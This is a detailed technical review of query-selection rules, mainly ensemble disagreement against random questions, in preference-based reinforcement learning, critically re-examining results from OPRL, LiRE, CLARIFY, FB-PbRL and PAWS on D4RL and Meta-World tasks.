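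When the teacher could call two segments equal, the uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules but still produced higher returns. This is evidence that asking more questions about nearly equal segments need not cancel the benefit of asking about uncertain ones. But this teacher labelled close calls as ties, and a person who guessed instead would add wrong answers to the training set.

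The benchmark also includes Walker and two robot-arm tasks, but the comparison of rules for choosing questions covers only Quadruped, where PEBBLE had already shown a gain. So the favourable evidence from these two papers comes from one robot, and the same two rules had shown no benefit on two others. Disagreement still became a common default. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment, on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies among the rules considered in *B-Pref*.

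More recently, *LEMUR* (2026), which describes a method for learning from several teachers with different goals, compared two ways of choosing questions. One chose them at random, and the other used entropy to pick the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing by entropy gave a modest gain over random choice, which recovered most of the achievable return. The amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered more than which segments it contained.

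Online results don't transfer directly to a fixed pool of recorded behaviour. An online agent keeps reaching new states as it improves, and reward models trained on older behaviour will tend to disagree there, so the rule can direct questions to behaviour that has only just appeared. An offline pool never gains new behaviour, but it may contain much more varied behaviour than a single agent produces, which means there are more varied questions to choose from.

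### Too few answers to start with

Before training, the networks' votes depend only on their random starting weights. If each of seven networks voted by coin toss, 55% of all pairs would get a 4–3 vote. The rule would then choose almost at random, despite requiring a lot of extra computation.

The maze experiments start close to this situation. Shin and colleagues trained each network for five passes over five answers, which is at most 25 updates, then began choosing questions by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues collected 175 of their 700 answers on the robot tasks before the agent started learning.

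Shin and colleagues varied the number of initial random answers on halfcheetah-random, using 25, 50 or 100. Disagreement beat random choice in all three cases, but its lead was largest with 50. They suggest that 25 answers were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without any chosen questions. Both explanations are plausible, but the test used only three seeds, on a dataset where training without any reward already gives a score of 80, so the pattern could be noise.

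### Near-duplicates in a batch

Retraining the reward models after every answer is slow, so many methods select questions in batches. A batch of the ten highest-scoring pairs may contain ten versions of the same comparison, such as a robot stumbling in one segment and walking in the other.

*BatchBALD* (2019) explains why information gain has this problem. The measure was meant for choosing one question at a time and retraining after each answer. Taking the top ten amounts to adding their separate scores, which ignores that one answer can make another less useful. In the confident 4–3 split, the first answer provides 0.49 nats. If the batch repeats that question and the teacher's errors are independent, the second answer adds only about 0.11. The separate scores add up to 0.97 nats, but the two answers together provide about 0.60. If the teacher never errs, the second answer adds nothing.

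The experimental evidence that duplicates do harm is weaker than the argument that they do. Choi and colleagues suspected that disagreement hurt LiRE on one task because of similar segments, but they didn't test this. In *B-Pref*, the agent asked 100 or 200 questions per session on Quadruped, so duplicates could easily have appeared. Yet plain disagreement did better than disagreement followed by a coverage step, which should have removed them.

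The coverage step may have been a poor filter. It joins the states of both segments into one long list and measures the distance between lists. Two clips of the same walk, half a stride apart, can look very different by this measure. This remedy didn't help, but a better one might.

Shin and colleagues avoid the problem in the mazes by asking one question per round, but it could arise on HalfCheetah, where they ask ten.

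### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement can reveal a mistake only if some of the models don't make it. Suppose the early questions in a maze task only compare segments from the right of the target, so every answer favours the segment further to the left. All seven networks may learn that further left is always better, which is false on the left of the target. They then agree on pairs from that side, so those pairs score 0 and the rule never selects them. Choosing pairs at random would eventually expose the mistake. If 5% of all pairs could expose it, 15 random questions would have a 54% chance of including at least one.

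The third assumption of query by committee matters here. A random sample of reward functions that fit the answers would include some that prefer the right-hand side, so the committee would split. But seven networks with the same architecture, training data and training procedure may extrapolate in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues made their models differ more by training each one on answers sampled with replacement from the full set. With 15 answers, each model would be trained on about ten different ones. Shin and colleagues found that different starting weights produced enough variety without this step.

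Some indirect evidence suggests that reward models share errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected answers only at the start of training, the learned reward captured just part of the true one. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely. Averaging several models didn't prevent this, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models agreed on the wrong reward or made different mistakes that didn't cancel out.

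A direct test would be easy in simulation, where the true return of every segment is available. One could count how many pairs have the worse segment ranked higher by all the networks, and check whether such pairs remain common as the number of chosen questions grows. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues report this count.

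## The first evidence: disagreement against random questions on D4RL

The first evidence for disagreement in offline learning comes from one set of experiments, in which Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing questions on D4RL datasets. These experiments also matter because later papers use OPRL with disagreement as the baseline they try to beat. Yang, Hu and colleagues, for instance, chose that variant "as it yields the best performance".

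### Five rules and very few choices

One of the five rules draws pairs at random. Each of the other four estimates uncertainty with either an ensemble of seven networks or 30 dropout passes through one network, then scores pairs by either the variance of the votes or information gain. The scripted teacher never made a mistake. The policies were trained with AWR, and each policy score is an average over three random seeds.

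Every rule started with the same number of random pairs, 5 in the mazes and 50 on HalfCheetah. The rules therefore differed in only 5 of the 10 answers in the smaller maze, 10 of 15 in the larger, and 150 of 200 on HalfCheetah. The traffic task had 10 rounds, and Shin and colleagues give no number for the kitchen.

They also don't say how many reward models the random arm used. If it used only one, any lead for the ensemble rules could come partly from averaging seven networks rather than from asking better questions.

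These are the scores on the five datasets that passed the degradation test, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the policy AWR trains on the true reward scores 100. The second column shows the higher of two scores, one from training with every reward set to zero and the other from training with a constant reward.

| Dataset | Uninformative reward | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
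|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| maze2d-medium | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| flow-merge (traffic) | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| kitchen-complete | about 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement scored higher than choosing them at random by about 15 points in each maze, 18 on HalfCheetah and 25 on the kitchen task. On the traffic task it scored 21 points lower. Most of the improvement in the mazes came from having any answers, however the questions were chosen. In the smaller maze, ten random questions raised the score from 13 to 78, and choosing five of the ten by disagreement instead added another 15.

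Dropout did poorly, with only one of its ten scores on these datasets higher than the score for random questions. The reason may be that dropout estimates a network's uncertainty poorly, as it did in other work that Zhou and Biyik cite.

### Four tasks out of five

Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that disagreement "outperforms the random baseline for all 5 tasks", but their table shows this for only four. Random questions did much better on the traffic task, as Shin and colleagues correctly say when describing it. The mistake appears in both the 2021 workshop version and the journal version, which have the same five rows of scores. Shin and colleagues correctly count three tasks on which disagreement was the best of the five rules.

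The journal version did correct the workshop version's claim that the HalfCheetah policy performed as well as the true-reward policy after 10 rounds. It reports that 10 rounds are not enough.

The journal version also adds eleven datasets that failed the degradation test. Across all 16 datasets, disagreement beat random questions on 14, losing only on the traffic task and on halfcheetah-medium-expert. Ensemble information gain beat random questions on 10 of the 16, dropout information gain on 6 and dropout disagreement on 4. If disagreement and random questions were equally good, disagreement would win on 14 or more of the 16 about once in 480 tries.

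This evidence is weaker than it looks, because six of the 14 wins are by less than 5 points, all on datasets where the policy hardly needs the reward. The wins on the selected tasks are larger but depend on very few runs.

### One bad run out of three

With three seeds, a single run that scores 0 instead of 100 lowers the average by 33 points, more than twice the lead in either maze. The main table doesn't show the spread between seeds.

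An appendix reports a statistic that is less sensitive to outliers, the *interquartile mean* (IQM). It discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. For three runs with scores R₁ < R₂ < R₃, Shin and colleagues calculate it as

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{0.25R_1 + R_2 + 0.25R_3}{1.5}$$

By this measure, disagreement beat random questions on all 15 datasets listed, but the appendix leaves out flow-merge, the one selected task on which disagreement had lost. Disagreement's lead shrinks from 15.3 to 6.7 points in the smaller maze, from 14.8 to 0.8 in the larger maze, and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah. It grows only in the kitchen, from 25.4 to 63.3. Information gain had the highest average in the kitchen, at 158.8, but its IQM there is 102.8, compared with 138.5 for disagreement.

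For three runs, this formula gives exactly the midpoint between the mean and the middle run. The middle run is therefore twice the IQM minus the mean, and one can recover it from the two tables:

| Dataset | Middle run, random questions | Middle run, disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 100.8 | 98.9 |
| maze2d-medium | 109.6 | 96.4 |
| halfcheetah-random | 102.5 | 89.5 |

Disagreement had the best average on only these three tasks, and the middle run with random questions did at least as well on all of them. In each maze, one bad run pulled down the average for random questions. The bad run scored at most 33 in the smaller maze and no better than a random policy in the larger one.

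The calculation assumes that both tables describe the same runs on the same scale. This can't be true for kitchen-complete, because it would give one disagreement run a negative return, and kitchen rewards are never negative. The second table may define 100 as the IQM of the true-reward runs instead of their mean. That would change the recovered scores somewhat, but random questions would stay ahead in the larger maze and on HalfCheetah even if one point in the second table equalled two in the first. The scores in the smaller maze are too close to show which method is better. Over the 14 datasets other than kitchen-complete, the middle run is better with disagreement on eight and with random questions on six.

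The pilot study with people also suggests that the random runs in the larger maze were unlucky. With 15 random questions, all six participants got returns of at least 116 there, while the scripted teacher's three runs averaged about 109. A teacher that never errs should do better than people.

Disagreement might therefore help mainly by avoiding a small set of random questions that happens to be uninformative. This would be useful because a user trains one policy and has no true reward for checking whether it is bad. But two bad runs out of six are far too few to estimate how often random questions fail, or to tell whether disagreement prevents these failures.

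### What a score of 100 is worth

The scores also depend on how well AWR did with the true rewards. The highest score for disagreement in the comparison is 176.4, on halfcheetah-expert. AWR's return with the true rewards was only 468 there, so this score corresponds to a return of about 1,044, compared with 11,329 for BEAR.

The selected tasks have a milder version of this problem. The table compares AWR's true-reward return with the best return among the other three algorithms that Shin and colleagues tested:

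| Dataset | AWR | Best of BCQ, BEAR and CQL |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 104.2 (BCQ) |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 107.9 (CQL) |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | 3,140.7 (CQL) |
| flow-merge | 160.3 | 334 (BCQ) |
| kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.8 (BEAR and CQL) |

The mazes are the only tasks where a score of 100 means a policy as good as the best that any of the four algorithms could learn. On halfcheetah-random, the 18-point lead for disagreement equals 52 units of return, while CQL can learn a policy from the same dataset with a return above 3,000. In the kitchen, the 25-point lead is less than a tenth of a unit. The mazes are therefore the most informative part of the AWR comparison, but each of the two leads there depends heavily on one bad run.

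### Changing the schedule and the number of models

Besides the number of initial questions on halfcheetah-random, Shin and colleagues varied the number of questions per round. The figures are interquartile means and appear to be returns, not normalised scores:

| Initial questions | Questions per round | Random questions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 34.2 | 41.6 |
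| 100 | 10 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 26.9 | 32.5 |

Disagreement did better than random questions in every row, which is mildly encouraging. But the best and worst results in the table are only 22 units apart, less than a fifth of a point on D4RL's scale. Going from 10 to 20 questions per round also lowered the return for both rules, even though it gave the reward model more answers (350 in total instead of 200, if the number of rounds stayed at 15). Shin and colleagues suggest the drop may have come from using training settings chosen for 10 questions per round, but it could also be noise. Since the extra answers appear to have done harm, this test is weak evidence about which answers are worth having.

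On hopper-medium, ensemble size affected information gain less than disagreement. Information gain earned returns of 1,089 with three networks, 1,092 with seven and 1,129 with fourteen. With 15, 30 and 60 dropout passes, disagreement earned 1,034, 1,054 and 1,062, while information gain earned 1,064, 1,117 and 1,087. All of these returns are also below what a constant reward earned on hopper-medium, so they are weak evidence about the questions.

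### Replacing AWR with CQL

In OPRL, the policy algorithm comes in only after the last question. If disagreement leads to a better reward model, CQL should benefit from it as well as AWR. Shin and colleagues ran this comparison on six tasks:

| Task | AWR, random | AWR, disagreement | CQL, random | CQL, disagreement | CQL, ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 |
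| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 |
| Hopper | 69.0 | 77.5 | 32.1 | 28.7 | 17.5 |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 68.4 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| flow-merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | −13.6 | 44.3 | 103.2 |
| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 71.4 |

(They don't identify the Hopper dataset, and its AWR scores match none of the Hopper rows in their main table.)

With CQL, disagreement beat random questions on three of the six tasks and lost on the other three. The winner changed on four tasks, with random questions now ahead on both mazes and Hopper, and disagreement ahead on the traffic task. Disagreement won with both algorithms only on HalfCheetah and the kitchen task.

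In the smaller maze, disagreement led random questions by about 8 units of return with AWR and trailed them by about 11 with CQL, so the reversal is not an effect of the scale. Anyone who had run only the CQL experiments would have concluded that random questions were better in the mazes, where Shin and colleagues first report that disagreement works best.

HalfCheetah gives better evidence that choosing questions helps. With CQL, this dataset passes the degradation test easily and a score of 100 corresponds to a return of 3,141, so the policy has learned something. All four query rules beat random questions, by 7 to 11 points. Disagreement's lead is about 257 units of return, or 2 points on D4RL's scale. But the four wins aren't independent, because all four rules are compared with the same three random-question runs. If those runs scored low by chance, all four rules would look good.

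Shin and colleagues conclude that dropout works better with CQL and ensembles work better with AWR. A dropout rule had the best CQL score on five of the six tasks. They suggest that query rules and policy algorithms may interact in complex ways, but differences between runs could produce a similar pattern. In the larger maze, CQL scored 33 with ensemble disagreement and 115 with ensemble information gain. Both rules use seven networks, start from 5 random pairs and choose 10 more, but they differ in how they score a pair. That is the only difference between them, and an 82-point gap seems too large to attribute to it from three runs alone.

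### More accurate rewards and worse policies

A more direct way to compare the questions is to leave the policy out. Shin and colleagues measured how often each reward model predicted the preferred segment in pairs it hadn't trained on:

| Task | Random, 5 rounds | Disagreement, 5 rounds | Random, 10 rounds | Disagreement, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 81.8% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 91.6% |
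| maze2d-medium | 64.6% | 65.0% | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| Hopper | 92.9% | 94.3% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 81.4% | 85.2% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| flow-merge | 80.8% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| Kitchen | 96.4% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

After 10 rounds, disagreement beat random questions on all six tasks by 0.8 to 9.7 percentage points, and dropout disagreement also beat them on all six. This is the most consistent evidence for disagreement in the paper, and it doesn't depend on how AWR or CQL performed. Shin and colleagues overstate the contrast a little when they write that accuracy with random questions barely improved after round 5, since it rose by 3 to 6 points on four of the tasks.

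The accuracy figures also cast doubt on one of the main results, disagreement's 15-point lead in AWR policy score on the smaller maze. The policy scores come from reward models trained for 5 rounds, and at that point reward models trained with either rule were about 82% accurate. Better predictions therefore can't explain the lead, but a single bad run with random questions can.

The traffic task shows the opposite mismatch. Here are all five rules after 10 rounds, in order of accuracy:

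| Rule | Held-out accuracy | AWR score | CQL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 84.1% | 110.1 | −13.6 |
| Ensemble information gain | 86.1% | 92.1 | 103.2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 88.1% | 89.0 | 44.3 |
| Dropout disagreement | 88.4% | 86.2 | 69.6 |
| Dropout information gain | 89.3% | 84.2 | 114.0 |

With AWR, the more accurate the reward model was, the lower its policy scored. With CQL, the least accurate reward model gave the worst policy and the most accurate gave the best.

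Accuracy can mislead because it is measured on recorded behaviour. Fu and colleagues made the traffic dataset with an agent that gave vehicles random accelerations. If the held-out pairs come from that dataset, a reward model can score well by correctly ranking examples of bad driving and still be wrong about the smooth traffic a good policy should produce.

The size of the learned rewards also affects the policy. Multiplying every reward by ten changes none of the predicted winners, so accuracy stays the same. But AWR weights each recorded action by exp(A/β), so the weight of an action with A/β = 1 would rise from about 2.7 to about 22,000, unless the implementation rescales or caps it. In CQL, larger rewards make the fixed penalty relatively weaker. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore lead to different policies, and the better one for AWR may be the worse one for CQL. Shin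 and colleagues report neither the size of the learned rewards nor the spread between seeds, so we can't tell whether this happened on the traffic task.

### A rough estimate of the answers saved

Shin and colleagues don't report how many questions each rule needed to reach a given performance, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate. It takes the accuracy that random questions reached after 10 rounds and finds when disagreement reached the same level, assuming that accuracy rose in a straight line between rounds 5 and 10. The totals include the random questions at the start:

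| Task | Answers with random questions | Answers with disagreement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 15 | about 12.5 | 17% |
| maze2d-medium | 15 | about 11.4 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 150 | about 112 | 25% |

At three to five seconds per answer, this saves a person less than 20 seconds in the mazes and two to three minutes on HalfCheetah. But the computer has to retrain seven networks after every round, which was too slow for the live sessions in the pilot study. For a set of 15 questions, asking four more at random would probably be easier than using disagreement.

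On Hopper and in the kitchen, disagreement was more accurate by round 5 than random questions were after 10 rounds. This saves a larger share of the rounds, but random questions had reached 93% and 96% accuracy by then, so there was little left to gain.

The savings may be small partly because the experiment stopped early. Between rounds 5 and 10, disagreement's lead in accuracy grew on five of the six tasks, and in the larger maze it rose from 0.4 to 9.7 points. This fits the older results on query by committee, in which chosen examples helped little at first and much more later. With a budget of hundreds of questions, disagreement could save a larger share of them.

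## Results with 500 to 2,000 answers on harder datasets

Shin and colleagues' main experiments used at most 200 answers, too few to show whether choosing questions by disagreement helps more when more answers are available. In 2024, Choi and colleagues compared this method with choosing questions at random, using 500 and 1,000 answers on datasets where a policy can't do well without a useful reward.

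### Eight robot-arm tasks

The data are the medium-replay recordings of eight Meta-World tasks. Choi and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on random pairs and ran the disagreement baseline (OPRL), which selects its own pairs, on the same recordings. In both cases they trained the policies with IQL. The table gives success rates in percent over six seeds, alongside the results of IQL with zero rewards and with the true rewards.

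| Task | Zero rewards | Random, 500 | Disagreement, 500 | Random, 1,000 | Disagreement, 1,000 | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 12.1 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 88.3 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| sweep-into | 24.7 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 28.3 | 78.8 |
| box-close | 0.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 93.4 |
| dial-turn | 16.1 | 50.2 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 51.3 | 75.4 |
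| lever-pull | 1.3 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 98.5 |
| sweep | 0.2 | 79.8 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 85.5 | 98.3 |
| drawer-open | 25.7 | 98.1 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Average | 10.3 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 86.1 |

On average, disagreement led by 2.1 points at 500 answers and trailed by 0.8 at 1,000. Based on the printed spreads, the standard error of each difference is about 1.5 points, so neither is clearly different from zero. Most of the lead at 500 comes from sweep, where disagreement fell behind at 1,000. On the three medium-expert datasets, disagreement trailed by about 6 points at 500 answers and 3 at 1,000.

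These datasets easily pass the zero-reward test, with an average of 10% for zero rewards and 86% for true ones. But on the first three tasks in the table, neither way of choosing questions did clearly better than zero rewards, even with 1,000 answers. The reward models had learned almost nothing that IQL could use, so any benefit from better questions would not have shown up in the results. On drawer-open, both methods were already close to 100%. On the remaining four tasks, disagreement led by 4 points on average at 500 answers and trailed by 3 at 1,000.

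Doubling the number of random answers raised the average by only 3.4 points. A rule for choosing questions that made each answer as useful as two random ones would therefore have gained about 3 points at 500 answers, which is hard to detect with a standard error of 1.5. The experiment can't rule out that such a rule would greatly reduce the number of answers needed, but it suggests that this would have done little for these policies, because a shortage of answers wasn't their main problem.

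### What changed besides the questions

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how questions were chosen, because the two methods trained their reward models differently. The ordinary method averaged three reward models and trained them for 300 passes over all the answers. The disagreement baseline used seven reward models and 500 passes. It started with 30% of its budget as random pairs and added another 10% every 50 passes. With a budget of 500, that is 150 random pairs followed by seven batches of 50.

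More models and longer training should help the disagreement baseline, and Choi and colleagues attribute its small gain to more consistent reward models. But if the first batch arrived after 50 training passes, the last batch was used for only 150, half as many as every answer received in the ordinary method. Batches of 50 can also contain near-duplicates. These differences have opposing effects, and no run removes them one at a time.

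The reward models may also have learned so little because they received too few updates. Each update used up to 512 pairs, so one pass over 500 answers was a single update, and the ordinary reward models received about 300. With 5,000 passes over the same 500 random answers, the average success rate rose from 40% to 57%. Nobody reran the disagreement baseline with this longer training, which would have been a much better test of its questions.

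### Ranked lists and a linear score

Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, averaged 74.8% with 500 answers and 82.9% with 1,000. It changes both the questions and the reward model.

LiRE draws segments at random but organises the comparisons as a sort. Suppose a list contains seven groups of segments, ordered from worst to best. The teacher compares a new segment with one from the fourth group. If the new segment is better, the teacher next compares it with one from the sixth group, and then with one from the fifth or seventh. Three answers are enough to place the segment relative to everything in the list. If the teacher declares a tie, the segment joins that group and the search ends.

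The reward model then trains on every pair that the list implies. This assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers, because placing a segment in a longer list takes more questions. At this setting, 500 answers cover about 237 segments and imply about 5,700 pairs, while 500 random questions cover 1,000 segments and give 500 pairs.

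LiRE also uses the linear formula from the one-person button experiment, and it keeps the summed rewards positive:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\hat R(\sigma^1) + \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

If each of three segments is preferred to the next with odds of 2.7 to 1, the exponential formula fits this with reward sums of 3, 2 and 1. The linear formula fits it with sums in the ratio 7.4 to 2.7 to 1, which puts the best segment much further above the second. Choi and colleagues suspect that this makes it easier for the policy to tell the best behaviour from behaviour that is only decent.

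Their other runs with 500 answers help separate the two changes. These are average success rates over the same eight tasks:

| Questions and formula | 300 passes | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, exponential | 40.4% | 56.7% |
| Random pairs, linear | 53.7% | Not reported |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 45.9% | 74.6% |
| Ranked lists, linear (LiRE) | 74.8% | 81.0% |

At 300 passes, the lists alone add about 5 points and the linear formula alone adds 13, but together they add 34. With longer training, the lists alone add 18 points, and the linear formula adds only 6 more. Part of the linear formula's benefit at 300 passes probably came from making up for short training.

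The lists also increase the amount of training. If a pass covers all 5,700 implied pairs, it takes 11 or 12 updates instead of one. We therefore can't tell from the published runs how much of the gain comes from the extra ranking information and how much from the extra updates. SeqRank builds much shorter lists. With the linear formula, it implies about 2.2 pairs per answer and averages 61.8%, between random pairs and LiRE, which is consistent with either explanation.

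The training loss matters too. When Choi and colleagues trained on several ranked segments at once instead of on pairs, the average score at 500 answers fell from 74.8% to 67.0%. The score fell from 79% to 18% on button-press-topdown-wall but rose from 78% to almost 100% on sweep.

LiRE averaged 66% with 200 answers, while the ordinary reward model averaged 44% with 1,000. This difference reflects the combined effect of the lists, the linear formula and the extra updates. A practical drawback of the lists is that each question depends on the answer to the previous one, so several people can't work on the same list at once.

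### Adding disagreement to a better learner

Disagreement might do better with a reward model that makes more of the answers. Choi and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, they gave the disagreement baseline the linear formula. On four tasks with 500 answers, its success rates compare with those of random pairs as follows:

| Task | Random pairs, linear | Disagreement, linear |
|---|---|---|
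| button-press-topdown | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| box-close | 11.3% | 47.3% |
| dial-turn | 77.3% | 71.3% |
| lever-pull | 70.2% | 86.7% |

The average lead of 10 points is the best result for disagreement in the paper, but most of that lead comes from box-close, where the reported spread is 40 points. The lever-pull figures are also hard to trust, because the same table gives 96.0% for disagreement with the exponential formula, while the paper's main table gives 54.7%.

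The other version combined disagreement with ranked lists, as mentioned earlier. After finishing each list, they trained the reward models and used the models' disagreement to choose segments for the next list. This helped on sweep-into and lever-pull and hurt only on button-press-topdown. LiRE alone succeeded 96% of the time on lever-pull with 500 answers, which left little room for improvement. The gain on sweep-into, where LiRE succeeded 49% of the time, is more meaningful.

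### Questions that the teacher can't answer

Choi and colleagues suspected that disagreement picks segments that are hard to tell apart, and *CLARIFY* (2025) offers more direct evidence for this. The paper describes a method that favours questions the teacher can answer clearly, and compares it with other methods on nine tasks, using Choi and colleagues' data. Its scripted teacher skips a question if the two segments' average rewards per step differ by less than half the average reward in the dataset.

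This teacher could answer the following shares of each method's questions:

| Task | Ordinary reward model | Disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| dial-turn | 47% | 32% | 76% |
| hammer | 50% | 13% | 63% |
| sweep-into | 37% | 26% | 69% |
| walker-walk | 36% | 16% | 47% |

The ordinary reward model's column shows the results without a rule for selecting questions. On average, selecting questions by disagreement halved the share that were answerable, from 43% to 21%. This would be expected if reward models disagree most often when the two options are about equally good. If skipped questions count towards a budget of 1,000, the disagreement baseline received about 130 usable answers on hammer, compared with about 500 for the ordinary method.

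It is less clear whether this made its policies worse. The researchers write that disagreement improved on the ordinary reward model in their main comparison. But without its two special training terms, their own method succeeded only 40% of the time on sweep-into, and they describe that version's performance as similar to the disagreement baseline's. The ordinary reward model succeeded 61% of the time on the same task with 1,000 answers.

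The CLARIFY paper also reports a small test in which people judged 100 pairs per run on walker-walk, over three runs. People gave a preference for 53% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, and 67% of those preferences agreed with the true reward. For pairs chosen by CLARIFY, the figures were 63% and 87%. Per 100 questions, disagreement produced about 36 correct and 18 wrong answers, and CLARIFY about 55 correct and 8 wrong. The resulting policies had returns of 266 for disagreement and 421 for CLARIFY. The test shows that CLARIFY chose better questions than disagreement, but not whether disagreement chose worse than chance, because no group was given random questions.

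The same paper's results give a reason for caution when comparing baselines across studies. With 500 answers, its ordinary reward model succeeded 50.5% of the time on dial-turn, almost the same as in the LiRE experiments. On sweep-into, it succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% in the LiRE experiments, even though the new teacher skipped many questions. That is a difference of 32 points between two versions of the same baseline, on a task where choosing questions by disagreement instead of at random had changed the result by 1 or 2 points.

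### Sixteen tasks with 2,000 answers

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave each method 2,000 answers on 16 Control Suite tasks across four simulated bodies, using data from agents that had explored without a task. The disagreement baseline was the strongest earlier method on three of the four bodies, but their own method, FB-PbRL, did far better.

FB-PbRL first learns how behaviour leads from one state to another, using the recording without any answers. It trains two networks, F and B, so that the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) estimates how much a policy will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The vector z contains 50 or 100 numbers and specifies the task. If the reward at each state is B(s)ᵀz, multiplying it by the expected visits and summing gives the Q-function directly:

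$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

FB-PbRL then learns z from the preference answers. It averages B over the states in each segment σ to get a vector b(σ), and uses zᵀb(σ) as the segment's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. While the networks stay fixed, the loss is convex in z, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Fitting z also requires estimating far fewer numbers than fitting the weights of a reward network. A last stage adjusts z, the networks and the policy together.

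These are average returns over the four tasks for each body, from five seeds:

| Body | Disagreement | CLARIFY | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search for z only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 272 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 249 | 233 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 603 | 379 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 337 | 318 | 102 | 69 | 571 |

(For the search alone on Cheetah, the paper prints an average of 344.7, but the four task scores average 424.)

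Disagreement beat CLARIFY on all four bodies, by 2% to 6%. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because both methods used the same kind of reward model and trained their policies with IQL. The result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the teacher was different. Here the teacher's threshold for a close call was 5% of the dataset's average reward instead of 50%, and there was no threshold in the point-mass tasks. Avoiding close calls helps less when the teacher can settle nearly all of them.

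The experiments don't show how choosing questions by disagreement compares with choosing them at random, because neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a version of OPRL that asks random questions. OPRL's large lead over LiRE on Quadruped and the point mass can't isolate the effect of disagreement, since LiRE also uses a different formula and different training settings. On Meta-World, LiRE had beaten the disagreement baseline by 32 points, so which method does better depends heavily on the data. One possible reason is that LiRE's ranked lists cover fewer segments, which could hurt it where only a few segments come near the goal.

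FB-PbRL's results bear on how to choose questions, because Yang, Hsu and colleagues drew its pairs at random. On every body, FB-PbRL with random questions beat IQL with 2,000 questions chosen by disagreement. In a separate test on Quadruped, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's average return by only about 10%, to roughly 740, which is still well above the disagreement baseline's 631 with 2,000 pairs.

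Much of FB-PbRL's advantage over the disagreement baseline seems to come from what the learner gets out of the unlabelled recording. When the researchers kept the pre-training but used an ordinary reward model to guide the later training, the average return was 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. This version closes about three quarters of the gap between the two methods on Cheetah, two thirds on Walker and two fifths on Quadruped.

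On Walker, all five earlier preference methods scored between 233 and 254, although they differ in how they choose questions and how they learn. IQL may have been unable to learn these tasks from this recording. Running IQL once with the true rewards would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

### Different learners with random questions

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the learning method contributes, because every method it compares learned from randomly drawn pairs. The experiments used ten Meta-World tasks, 50 or 500 answers and ten seeds. The segments came from four policies of different skill, and the scripted teacher preferred the segment whose actions an expert policy would be more likely to take. Unlike the other studies, this one had no larger recording to relabel, so the policies learned only from the segments in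 the questions.

Most methods train the policy on learned rewards for individual steps. These rewards are uncertain because the answers concern whole segments, and many ways of dividing the credit among the steps fit those answers equally well. PAWS addresses this by giving every action in a segment the same weight, based on the score of the whole segment, and training the policy by weighted copying.

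| Learner | Success rate, 50 answers | Success rate, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all segments | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| IQL with learned advantages | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS with weights for single steps | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

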